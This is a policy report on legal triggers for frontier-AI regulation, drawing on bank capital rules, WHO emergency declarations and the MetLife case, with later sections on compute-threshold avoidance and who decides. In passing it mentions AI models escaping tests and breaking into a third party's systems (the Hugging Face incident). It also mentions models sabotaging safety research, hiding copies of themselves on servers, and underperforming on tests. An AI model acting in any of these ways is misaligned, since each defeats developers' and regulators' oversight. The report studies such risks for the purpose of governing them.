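### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still counted as well capitalised, the top regulatory category, shortly before it failed in March 2023. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, almost twice the minimum for a bank in that category.

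The ratio looked healthy partly because of how SVB accounted for its bonds. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. SVB classified most of them as "held to maturity", and accounting rules let a bank ignore changes in the market price of bonds it intends to keep. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records that by the third quarter of 2022 SVB's unrealised losses equalled 110% of its capital, so it would have had no capital left if it had been forced to sell everything.

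The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had flagged the danger at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in June 2022. Examiners lowered the bank's rating in August and planned an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed. On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The 90-day deadline never started, because SVB had not fallen into even the first of the three undercapitalised categories.

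Regulators did have optional powers that don't depend on capital. After a hearing, they can treat an unsafe bank as if it were one category lower, though not as critically undercapitalised. They can also demand a plan to fix poor management or risky assets. But Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had never used this second power to escalate a concern, and the FDIC had used it three times since January 2018.

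GAO has recommended compulsory triggers based on other measures since 2011. The regulators studied the idea and decided not to recommend it to Congress. FDIC officials accepted that such triggers could help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures, but warned that the measures relevant to past crises might not be relevant to the next one. According to GAO, Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

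### What bank triggers suggest for AI

A compulsory response comes too late if the measure that triggers it changes too late. Prompt corrective action largely solved the problem of regulators failing to act on low capital, but it couldn't make low capital appear any sooner. Regulators could have used their optional powers earlier, but mostly didn't. An AI law would therefore do best to attach at least some compulsory duties to an early measure such as training compute, even though that measure is crude.

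The FDIC's warning also applies to AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, legislators might want to write a trigger around models that escape from tests, but the next serious incident could be quite different.

The exception to the 90-day deadline is also worth copying. Action remains the default, and officials can depart from it only for a limited time and with a written justification. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can close an alert from its scientific panel without giving reasons.

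Capital ratios have a great advantage over AI tests because they rest on settled accounting rules. Banks report their figures every quarter in a standard form, and a ratio of 6% means much the same at two different banks. AI testers have no such shared rules, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method. SVB looked safer than it was even under detailed rules, so a company with a say in how to test its own models would have far more room to look safer than it is.

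The remedies also differ. A troubled bank can raise capital and return to a higher capital category, and if that fails, a receiver can close it and pay depositors. A developer can add safeguards to a dangerous model, but closing the company would not remove copies of the model that someone had already stolen or downloaded.

Much of this evidence exists because the law requires it. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate what the regulator did and recommend changes. The US state AI laws require companies to report incidents, but they don't appear to require a similar review of the regulator's performance, which would be inexpensive to add.

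### World Health Organization emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a trigger based almost entirely on judgement. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The regulations set no minimum number of cases or deaths.

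The Director-General first convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, who advise on whether the event qualifies. The Director-General must consider their advice, along with information from the affected country and the scientific evidence, but doesn't have to follow it. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus and most of its members opposed the declaration.

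The declarations on Ebola and COVID-19 came at very different speeds:

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO learned of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| Committee first met | 6 August 2014 | 22 January 2020 |
| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Time taken | 138 days | 30 days |
| Reported cases by then | About 1,700 | About 7,800 |
| Reported deaths by then | 932 | 170 |

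The delay over Ebola came from convening the committee late, since the declaration came only two days after the committee first met. Senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about its political and economic effects, according to internal emails that later became public. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

For COVID-19, the Director-General convened the committee within about three weeks, but its members were divided and asked for more information. Confirmed cases rose from 581 to more than 7,800 in the week before it met again, partly because testing was catching up. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the Director-General could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020.

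The eight days probably mattered less than how governments responded to the declaration. A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which countries are free to ignore. The same panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen. They took much more notice on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal effect at the time.

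### The "pandemic emergency" level

In June 2024, the WHO's members added a higher level to the regulations, and it took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments. A "pandemic emergency" must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency, and a communicable disease must be the cause. It must also meet four further conditions:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
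- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society

The Director-General again decides, with the committee's advice, whether to declare a pandemic emergency. The resulting recommendations are still not binding, so the new level is mainly a stronger warning, but other agreements can attach duties to it. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, drug makers that join a planned sharing scheme would set aside part of their production for the WHO during a pandemic emergency.

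The higher level wouldn't have helped with the delay over Ebola, which came before the first level was declared. Negotiators considered a lower level, an "early action alert", but left it out of the final text.

AI legislators could borrow the phrase "at high risk of", which lets the Director-General act before harm occurs. California, for example, could make companies report any loss of control that created a high risk of death or injury, instead of only those that caused death or injury. The rule would be harder to apply, but officials would be much more likely to hear about near misses.

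The delay over Ebola also shows the value of letting advisers start the process themselves. The EU's scientific panel can do this, whereas the Emergency Committee meets only when the Director-General calls it.

The comparison with AI is weaker on evidence, because outsiders can detect an outbreak more easily than a dangerous model. Countries have reasons to hide outbreaks, since others may respond with travel and trade bans, but outbreaks are hard to hide for long. Laboratories in many countries can test for the same virus, and doctors abroad will eventually see cases. A developer may be the only one able to examine an unreleased model, so a dangerous one could stay secret on its servers for months.

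### The MetLife designation

After the 2008 crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators, designate companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council can do so if it determines that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. Business Insurance (2016) notes that the insurers AIG and Prudential were also subject to the extra reporting and stress tests that come with designation, but only MetLife sued.

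On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate, but the council's reasoning failed for two main reasons.

One ground for the ruling was that the council had departed from its own published standards. Its guidance had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed the distress and considered what would follow. It had also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to significantly damage the economy, but in the judge's words it "never explained how it would result" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*). An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge and explain the change.

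The other reason, Courthouse News reports, was that the council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring costs when it decided whether to regulate power plants.

The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under the Trump administration. By October 2018, the council had released every other company it had designated in this way. The statute still allowed the council to designate companies, but no such designations remained in force.

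### What the ruling means for AI designations

An agency that publishes criteria for designating AI models gives developers grounds to sue if it departs from them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court that decided MetLife's case would hear challenges to emergency orders and could overturn an order for being arbitrary. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for making one, so a Secretary worried about lawsuits might prefer not to publish any. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Secretary to publish them.

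A statute should also settle the two questions the council got wrong. If an authority must estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe before designating a model, the developer can challenge almost any figure. The statute could instead let the authority designate a model based on what it can do and how severe the harm could be. It could also specify whether the authority must consider the cost to the developer, and at what stage.

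The timing of court challenges carries over less well to AI models. MetLife's designation lasted 15 months before the judge struck it down, and the company changed little in that time. A frontier model could be obsolete after 15 months, so whichever side won, the developer might already have replaced the model or customers might no longer want it. Entity-based triggers are better suited to long court cases, because the company will usually still exist when the judge rules.

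## How triggers are avoided and how they go out of date

A trigger can stop working in two ways. Its threshold can stop matching what models can do, so dangerous models fall below it even though nobody is trying to evade the law. Or a company can arrange its training, corporate structure or tests to stay outside the law. These problems need different remedies. An anti-evasion clause doesn't address a model that falls below the threshold simply because it is efficient, and a better threshold helps little if companies can choose how to measure themselves against it.

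### Frontier models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is the clearest sign that the 10^26 threshold is going out of date. Kaplan disclosed it on 4 December 2026, in the same article as Anthropic's loss figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and added that outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

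*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, relays Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. The EU also counts the computation spent on synthetic data, so its totals could be higher.

If one of these models took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would not be a frontier model under California, New York or Illinois law, and it would not meet the first of South Korea's three conditions. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for it under SB 53, even if it were the most capable model on sale.

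Anthropic probably remains covered, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, having used more than 10^26 operations. The threshold may therefore still cover the most dangerous models. But New York and Illinois settled on 10^26 in 2026 without public figures showing whether the leading models were above or below it.

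backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may be able to do the same work. MIRI's draft treaty allows for this by starting its ban at 10^24 and restricting research into better training methods.

### Did the threshold exclude the Hugging Face break-in?

McCandlish has also claimed that a 10^26 compute threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. California officials gave a different reason. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The news site Mission Local, which reported the remark, attributes this to the law's narrow list of reportable incidents, not to compute.

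SB 53 would also have excluded the incident if both models fell below its compute threshold, because it requires reports only about frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the two models took. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which also used 10^26, would have covered the break-in, so he evidently doubts that compute was the problem.

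McCandlish's claim is possible, but the public evidence doesn't support it. If California had amended the law to lower the threshold to 10^25 but kept the same definition of an incident, OpenAI would still not have had to report the break-in.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it needs:

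C = C₀ ÷ 6^t

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 when 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

By then, a law with a 10^26 threshold could miss models with exactly the capability that legislators had in mind.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The estimate MIRI cited for its treaty falls in between.

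| Estimated efficiency gain | Time until a capability needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Reason Foundation) | 53 months |
| Threefold a year (MIRI) | 25 months |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months |

These are averages, so the cost of training a particular capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, could fall much faster or more slowly. But even the slowest rate would make a threshold badly out of date within five years.

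Developers have also been using more compute. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The think tank cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that figure by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

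Kaplan's remark about outside estimates suggests that these forecasts may be too high. Even so, a fixed threshold will cover more and more unremarkable models while missing some efficient and capable ones.

Some dangers, such as weak safeguards, don't show up in compute, so even a well-chosen compute threshold can't measure them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

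### Computation spent on answers

Training thresholds also exclude inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Many newer models reason at length before they reply, and they often do better on hard problems when they can use more computation.

A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. A user with a harder problem might have the model make 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, then keep the best:

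(2 × 10^11) × 10^5 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^19 operations

The second user spends 100,000 times as much and may solve a problem that the first could not. The model's training compute, and therefore its legal status, is the same in both cases.

For inference, the relevant quantity is how much computation someone can use on one difficult task. Adding inference to the training total wouldn't measure this, because the sum would grow with the number of customers, and a popular chatbot could cross any threshold by answering enough simple requests. A law could require developers to test each model with the most computation per task that they offer customers or use themselves, and to repeat the tests if they raise that limit substantially.

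### Should the threshold drop to 10^25?

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

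At the rental price assumed earlier for a 10^26 run, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more companies will be able to as chips get cheaper, so Sacks is right that the number will grow. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, though, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one this large. Companies that put a model this large on the European market already have to notify the Commission.

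Kaplan's disclosure is the best argument for lowering the threshold to 10^25. A model can use far less than 10^26 and still be several times over 10^25, so the change would probably cover many of the Claude models that the state laws miss. It would add to Anthropic's own obligations as well as its rivals'. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

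The right threshold also depends on the duty. Registering a model and running standard tests is a modest burden for a company that has just spent $11 million on training, but continuous outside verification could be a serious one. Congress could therefore require registration and testing from 10^25, and reserve heavier duties for large companies and for models with worrying test results. That would meet most of Sacks's objection while ensuring that capable models are still examined.

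### Do companies really stay below legal thresholds?

The best evidence of avoidance comes from French labour law, where many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that they clustered just below 50 employees, with the number of firms dropping sharply at the threshold. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest cost was enough to change behaviour.

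There are too few frontier developers for a similar statistical study. A better model is also worth far more to them than a fiftieth employee is to a small manufacturer, so hardly any would accept a noticeably worse model to avoid publishing a report. Developers are more tempted to stay below a threshold when they are close to it and the duty is heavy, such as a long halt in training.

Better efficiency also makes a compute threshold easier to avoid. A company that can get the same performance from 9 × 10^25 FLOP as from 1.1 × 10^26 loses nothing by staying below 10^26. There is no public evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 for legal reasons, and the wish to save money is enough to explain it.

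### Counting compute

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold would be to stop the main training run early and treat any later training as a separate project. SB 53 prevents this by counting that training toward the threshold too, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

The EU's more detailed rules leave a different opening, because they exclude computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. In the earlier EU example, a company spent 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP generating text that it kept private, which took its total to 1.1 × 10^25. If it had put all that text online, its count might have been:

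8.4 × 10^24 + 0.6 × 10^24 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the threshold, even though the model is the same. Publishing the text would help rivals, so this trick has limited appeal, and the Commission could reject it as a pretext. A law could close the gap by counting all data that a developer generates or pays others to generate, whether or not the developer publishes it.

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute, so a company could also try to stay below the trigger by choosing the method that gives the lowest estimate. The remedy is to base the duty to notify on the top of the range. A company would then have to notify the Commission once its estimate exceeded 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

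Developers should also have to keep the records behind their estimates. Dean and Larsen propose logs of computing jobs, which would let an inspector reconstruct the total. They concede that basic logs would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, so their scheme adds tougher auditing.

### Derived models

A company can also build a small model from a large one, keeping much of the original's ability at a much lower cost. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists methods such as pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantisation, which stores its parameters less precisely.

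Imagine a laboratory that trains a 500-billion-parameter model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The model writes one trillion tokens of text, which takes about 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory adds nine trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on the mixture:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Even with the synthetic text included, the small model's total is 4 × 10^24 operations. In California, the large model makes the laboratory a frontier developer, but the small model that customers use needs no transparency report. In the EU, the laboratory might have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the small model. The small model is below the 10^25 threshold, the computation used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total, and the laboratory never put the large model on the market.

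New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, but the March 2026 amendment removed that coverage. A simpler remedy would be to add the parent's compute to a distilled model's total, but this would also cover tiny models that run on phones and can do very little. Under a better rule, a derived model would have the same status as its parent unless the developer showed that it was much less capable.

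Under the EU's one-third test for modified models, three companies could also each add a quarter of the original compute in turn without any of them becoming the provider. The law could address this by adding their modifications together.

### Affiliates and partners

SB 53 counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, but it doesn't clearly do the same for compute. The definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology describes a frontier developer as a "person" who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

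One subsidiary could therefore spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, and a sister company could spend 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The finished model would be a frontier model because its training used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but on a literal reading neither company would be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, but adding affiliates' compute to the definition would be easier than waiting for a lawsuit.

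A laboratory and a cloud company can divide the work of training a model under a contract, without either controlling the other. The law should therefore combine the compute of companies that train a model under a shared plan, whether or not they have a common owner.

Revenue tests can lag behind a company's growth even when the company isn't trying to avoid them. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's monthly check would shorten that delay.

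### Internal deployment

If duties begin only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid them by keeping the model in-house. Drafters can address this by applying the duties from training or first internal use. SB 53 does this in part, but the public learns little about the results. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the law's public disclosure rules late in the process and made the summaries sent to the state confidential.

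*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it. The company wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in, but not a model sabotaging its developer's safety research or hiding a copy of itself on the developer's servers. The FRONTIER Act's wording, which covers any loss of control over a frontier model, is better suited to internal use.

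California may go further than OpenAI asked. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations for compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, so some duties would apply regardless of any frontier threshold.

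### Choosing the tests

Developers can avoid a capability threshold by exploiting other choices, such as which version of the model to test, which tools to provide and how many attempts to allow. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each task in a test, and its attempts are independent. If it gets 20 attempts at each task, its expected score is:

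1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would halt training at a score of 80% on a listed benchmark. This model would score far below that with one attempt per task and above it with 20. Allowing 20 attempts is the more realistic test for a task such as finding a software flaw, where an attacker loses little by failing and can keep trying.

The law should let an agency set minimum conditions for tests, including the tools a model can use, the number of attempts it gets and any extra training. Developers should have to report every relevant test they ran, so they can't repeat an evaluation and report only the convenient result. Keeping some tasks secret would make it harder to train a model to get a particular score.

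### Combining criteria

Combining compute with other criteria can help with both failures, depending on how the law combines them. If a law requires every criterion to be met, as South Korea's does with its three, each one gives a company another way to avoid the obligation. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the law can cover models that the compute threshold misses. For example, the European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

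Applying a law when any one of several triggers is met also brings in more companies that pose little danger. A reasonable compromise is to require testing of models that meet any one trigger, and reserve the most expensive duties for developers that meet all of them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, support the first half of this approach. They would use compute to identify models that need a closer look, and evaluations to help decide which safeguards are appropriate.

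### Anti-avoidance clauses

Legislators can't foresee every way a company might split itself or its training runs to stay below a threshold, but a general anti-avoidance clause lets an authority ignore arrangements made for that purpose. The EU already has such a clause for large online platforms in Article 13 of its Digital Markets Act, which forbids companies from dividing up their services to get around the law's size thresholds.

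An AI law could apply the same principle to compute, revenue and spending. A company's purpose would be hard to prove, because there are often good technical reasons to train a model in stages or distil a smaller one. Specific counting rules are easier to apply, so the general clause is most useful as a backup for tricks the rules don't mention. It would not cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold without any manipulation.

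### Adjustable thresholds

An authority can adjust a threshold in response to better training methods only if it can lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

An automatic formula would avoid the wait for officials to act, but legislators would first have to decide what it should track. To keep covering one fixed dangerous capability at sixfold yearly gains, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall like this:

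| Time from now | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Within three years, a falling threshold would cover a great many developers, most of them harmless. A relative threshold, set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run, would cover far fewer, but as runs grew it would stop covering models that are still just as dangerous. The falling threshold suits a law meant to keep a particular weapon capability out of reach, while the relative one suits a law meant to give early warning of new capabilities.

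The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than either formula. But developers need to know in advance whether they are covered, so each new definition should come with a fixed start date and a published testing method.

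### Independent measurement

Outside measurement makes it harder for a company to misreport its compute or choose easy tests. It doesn't fix an outdated threshold, since the state laws still don't cover a model that an auditor confirms was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But it can show legislators that the threshold needs to change. If someone independent had been collecting compute figures for the state, California would not have had to wait for Kaplan's article.

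Anthropic has offered some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations verify such figures from inside the company. California has recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

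Evaluators who work by agreement with a company may have to accept its limits. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence from its report on AI acceleration, but it could not publish that evidence. OpenAI imposed tighter limits when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reported that the inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A law giving evaluators a right to the relevant records would prevent a developer from ruling out the most awkward questions in advance.

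## Who decides that a trigger has been crossed

A right to the relevant records lets an evaluator measure a model properly, but it doesn't settle who decides what the measurements mean in law. Applying a trigger involves four separate roles:

- measuring, which produces a figure such as a FLOP count or a score on a hacking test
- interpreting, which means judging whether that figure meets the legal condition
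- declaring, which is the formal finding that changes a model's or company's legal status
- acting, which means enforcing duties or restricting the model

| Regime | Measures | Interprets | Declares | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Attorney general, through the courts |
| South Korea's Article 32 | Developer | Developer, with help from a support desk | Nobody | Science minister |
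| EU compute presumption | Provider | Provider, then the Commission if the provider contests it | Nobody needs to | Commission |
| EU designation | Provider or the AI Office | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| EU panel alert | Panel members, mostly from public evidence | Panel | Commission | Commission |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order after a referral | Licensed verifier | Verifier, then the Secretary of Commerce | Secretary | Secretary |
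| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | NSA director | NSA director | Nobody, unless the developer cooperates |

Letting the same official set a threshold and apply it saves time but removes a chance to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to check either decision.

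The US government has also acted without formally finding that a model met any condition. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The agencies had five weeks left to set their classified threshold, and OpenAI had no finding to dispute.

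It also matters whether several bodies can each raise an alarm or must all agree. Suppose the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel would each notice 60% of dangerous models, and that their oversights are independent. The chance that at least one of them notices a given model is:

1 − 0.4^2 = 84%

If two parties each had an independent 60% chance of noticing that a trigger had been crossed, and both had to notice it, the chance would be only 0.6^2 = 36%. The EU and the FRONTIER Act rightly avoid this requirement. The Commission can designate a model without an alert, and the Secretary can issue an order without a referral.

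### Comparing the six arrangements

| Who decides | Access to evidence | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Openness to challenge | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (California) | Complete | High | None | Immediate | Low, since outsiders rarely see the reasoning | Misses models |
| A number (EU presumption) | Needs the developer's figures | Little needed | High, if the count is honest | Often before training | High, since the provider can argue for an exception | Misses efficient models, catches harmless large ones |
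| Agency (European Commission) | Good, using legal powers | Depends on staff | Independent of developers, less so of politics | Weeks or months | High, with a right to reply and go to court | Misses models |
| Expert panel (EU) | Poor for unreleased models | High and broad | Fairly high | Slow, since it needs 31 votes | Low for the alert, high for any designation | Misses models |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Very good | High | Weakened by the developer's fee | 72 hours from finding to referral | Fairly high, through a hearing on any order | Could go either way |
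| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Depends on the developer's consent for unreleased models | High, but only on hacking | Independent of developers, but has its own use for hacking tools | Up to 30 days of access | Almost none | Unknown |

Agencies probably overlook dangerous models more often than they designate harmless ones, because officials are likely to be sued only for the second mistake. MetLife's court victory shows that such suits can succeed. The FRONTIER Act repeats this imbalance, since it gives developers a hearing and access to a court but contains no procedure for challenging the Secretary's refusal to issue an order.

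A verifier's fee encourages it to be lenient, but the threat of losing its licence encourages it to be cautious. Too much caution would do limited damage, because the Secretary can decline to act on a weak referral.

Errors are hardest to predict when the test is secret. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that large developers may benefit from executive discretion if they trust their influence with officials. It also points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with "trusted partners" before everyone else gets access. A developer that benefited from such a decision would have no reason to complain.

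Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them.

### One model under every regime

Cedar is a hypothetical company that does business in the United States, the EU and South Korea. It trained its largest model to date with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and Cedar uses it only internally. Cedar has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and had $2 billion in revenue last year, its first year of sales.

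Suppose Cedar then trains a second model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it is no better at hacking than the first.

| Regime | First model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Second model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duties | Cedar is a large frontier developer |
| South Korea | Fails the first of three conditions | Meets the first, but the other two need judgement |
| EU compute presumption | Above the line, but the Act may not cover internal use | Same |
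| EU designation or alert | Possible only if the Act covers the model | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties and no emergency orders | Framework, yearly audit and possible emergency orders, but no verifier |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA could label it if Cedar offers access | Same |

Of these regimes, the US executive order best fits the first model's danger, but it imposes no duty. It also may not work as intended here, because the White House text sets the government's access for the 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners, and Cedar doesn't plan to release this model to anyone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a company with nothing to release has less reason to want that.

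In the EU, Cedar would probably have to notify the Commission if the model's work is essential to a product Cedar sells there, but not if Cedar uses the model only for research. The scientific panel could do little to help, because its members would have no way to test the model and might not know it existed.

Using three times as much compute changes Cedar's legal obligations in the United States, even though the second model is no more dangerous. In California, Cedar must now publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois will require Cedar to file with them from January 2027. In South Korea, Cedar could still argue that it doesn't "provide" the model to anyone.

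Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would be a large developer, but it would not have to hire a verifier unless it had over $3 billion more in revenue and at least $7 billion more in AI spending. The Secretary could order Cedar to stop using the model internally, but would probably have to learn of the danger from Cedar's own reports.

The bill's protections for developers also wouldn't cover the first model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, federal officials can restrict a *frontier model* because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, but a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't count as a frontier model. The Commerce Department could therefore still try to restrict it with an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic, without first offering a hearing.

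### What Congress can delegate

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand these roles to others. When Congress delegates to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that this means a clear general policy and clear boundaries on the agency's authority.

This is an easy test to pass. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk is almost certainly enough guidance.

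Some justices want a stricter rule. In a 2019 dissent, Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions itself and leave agencies only to fill in details. An agency could probably still adjust a compute figure under that rule. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would be more vulnerable to challenge, because it leaves the agency to define its highest level of concern entirely.

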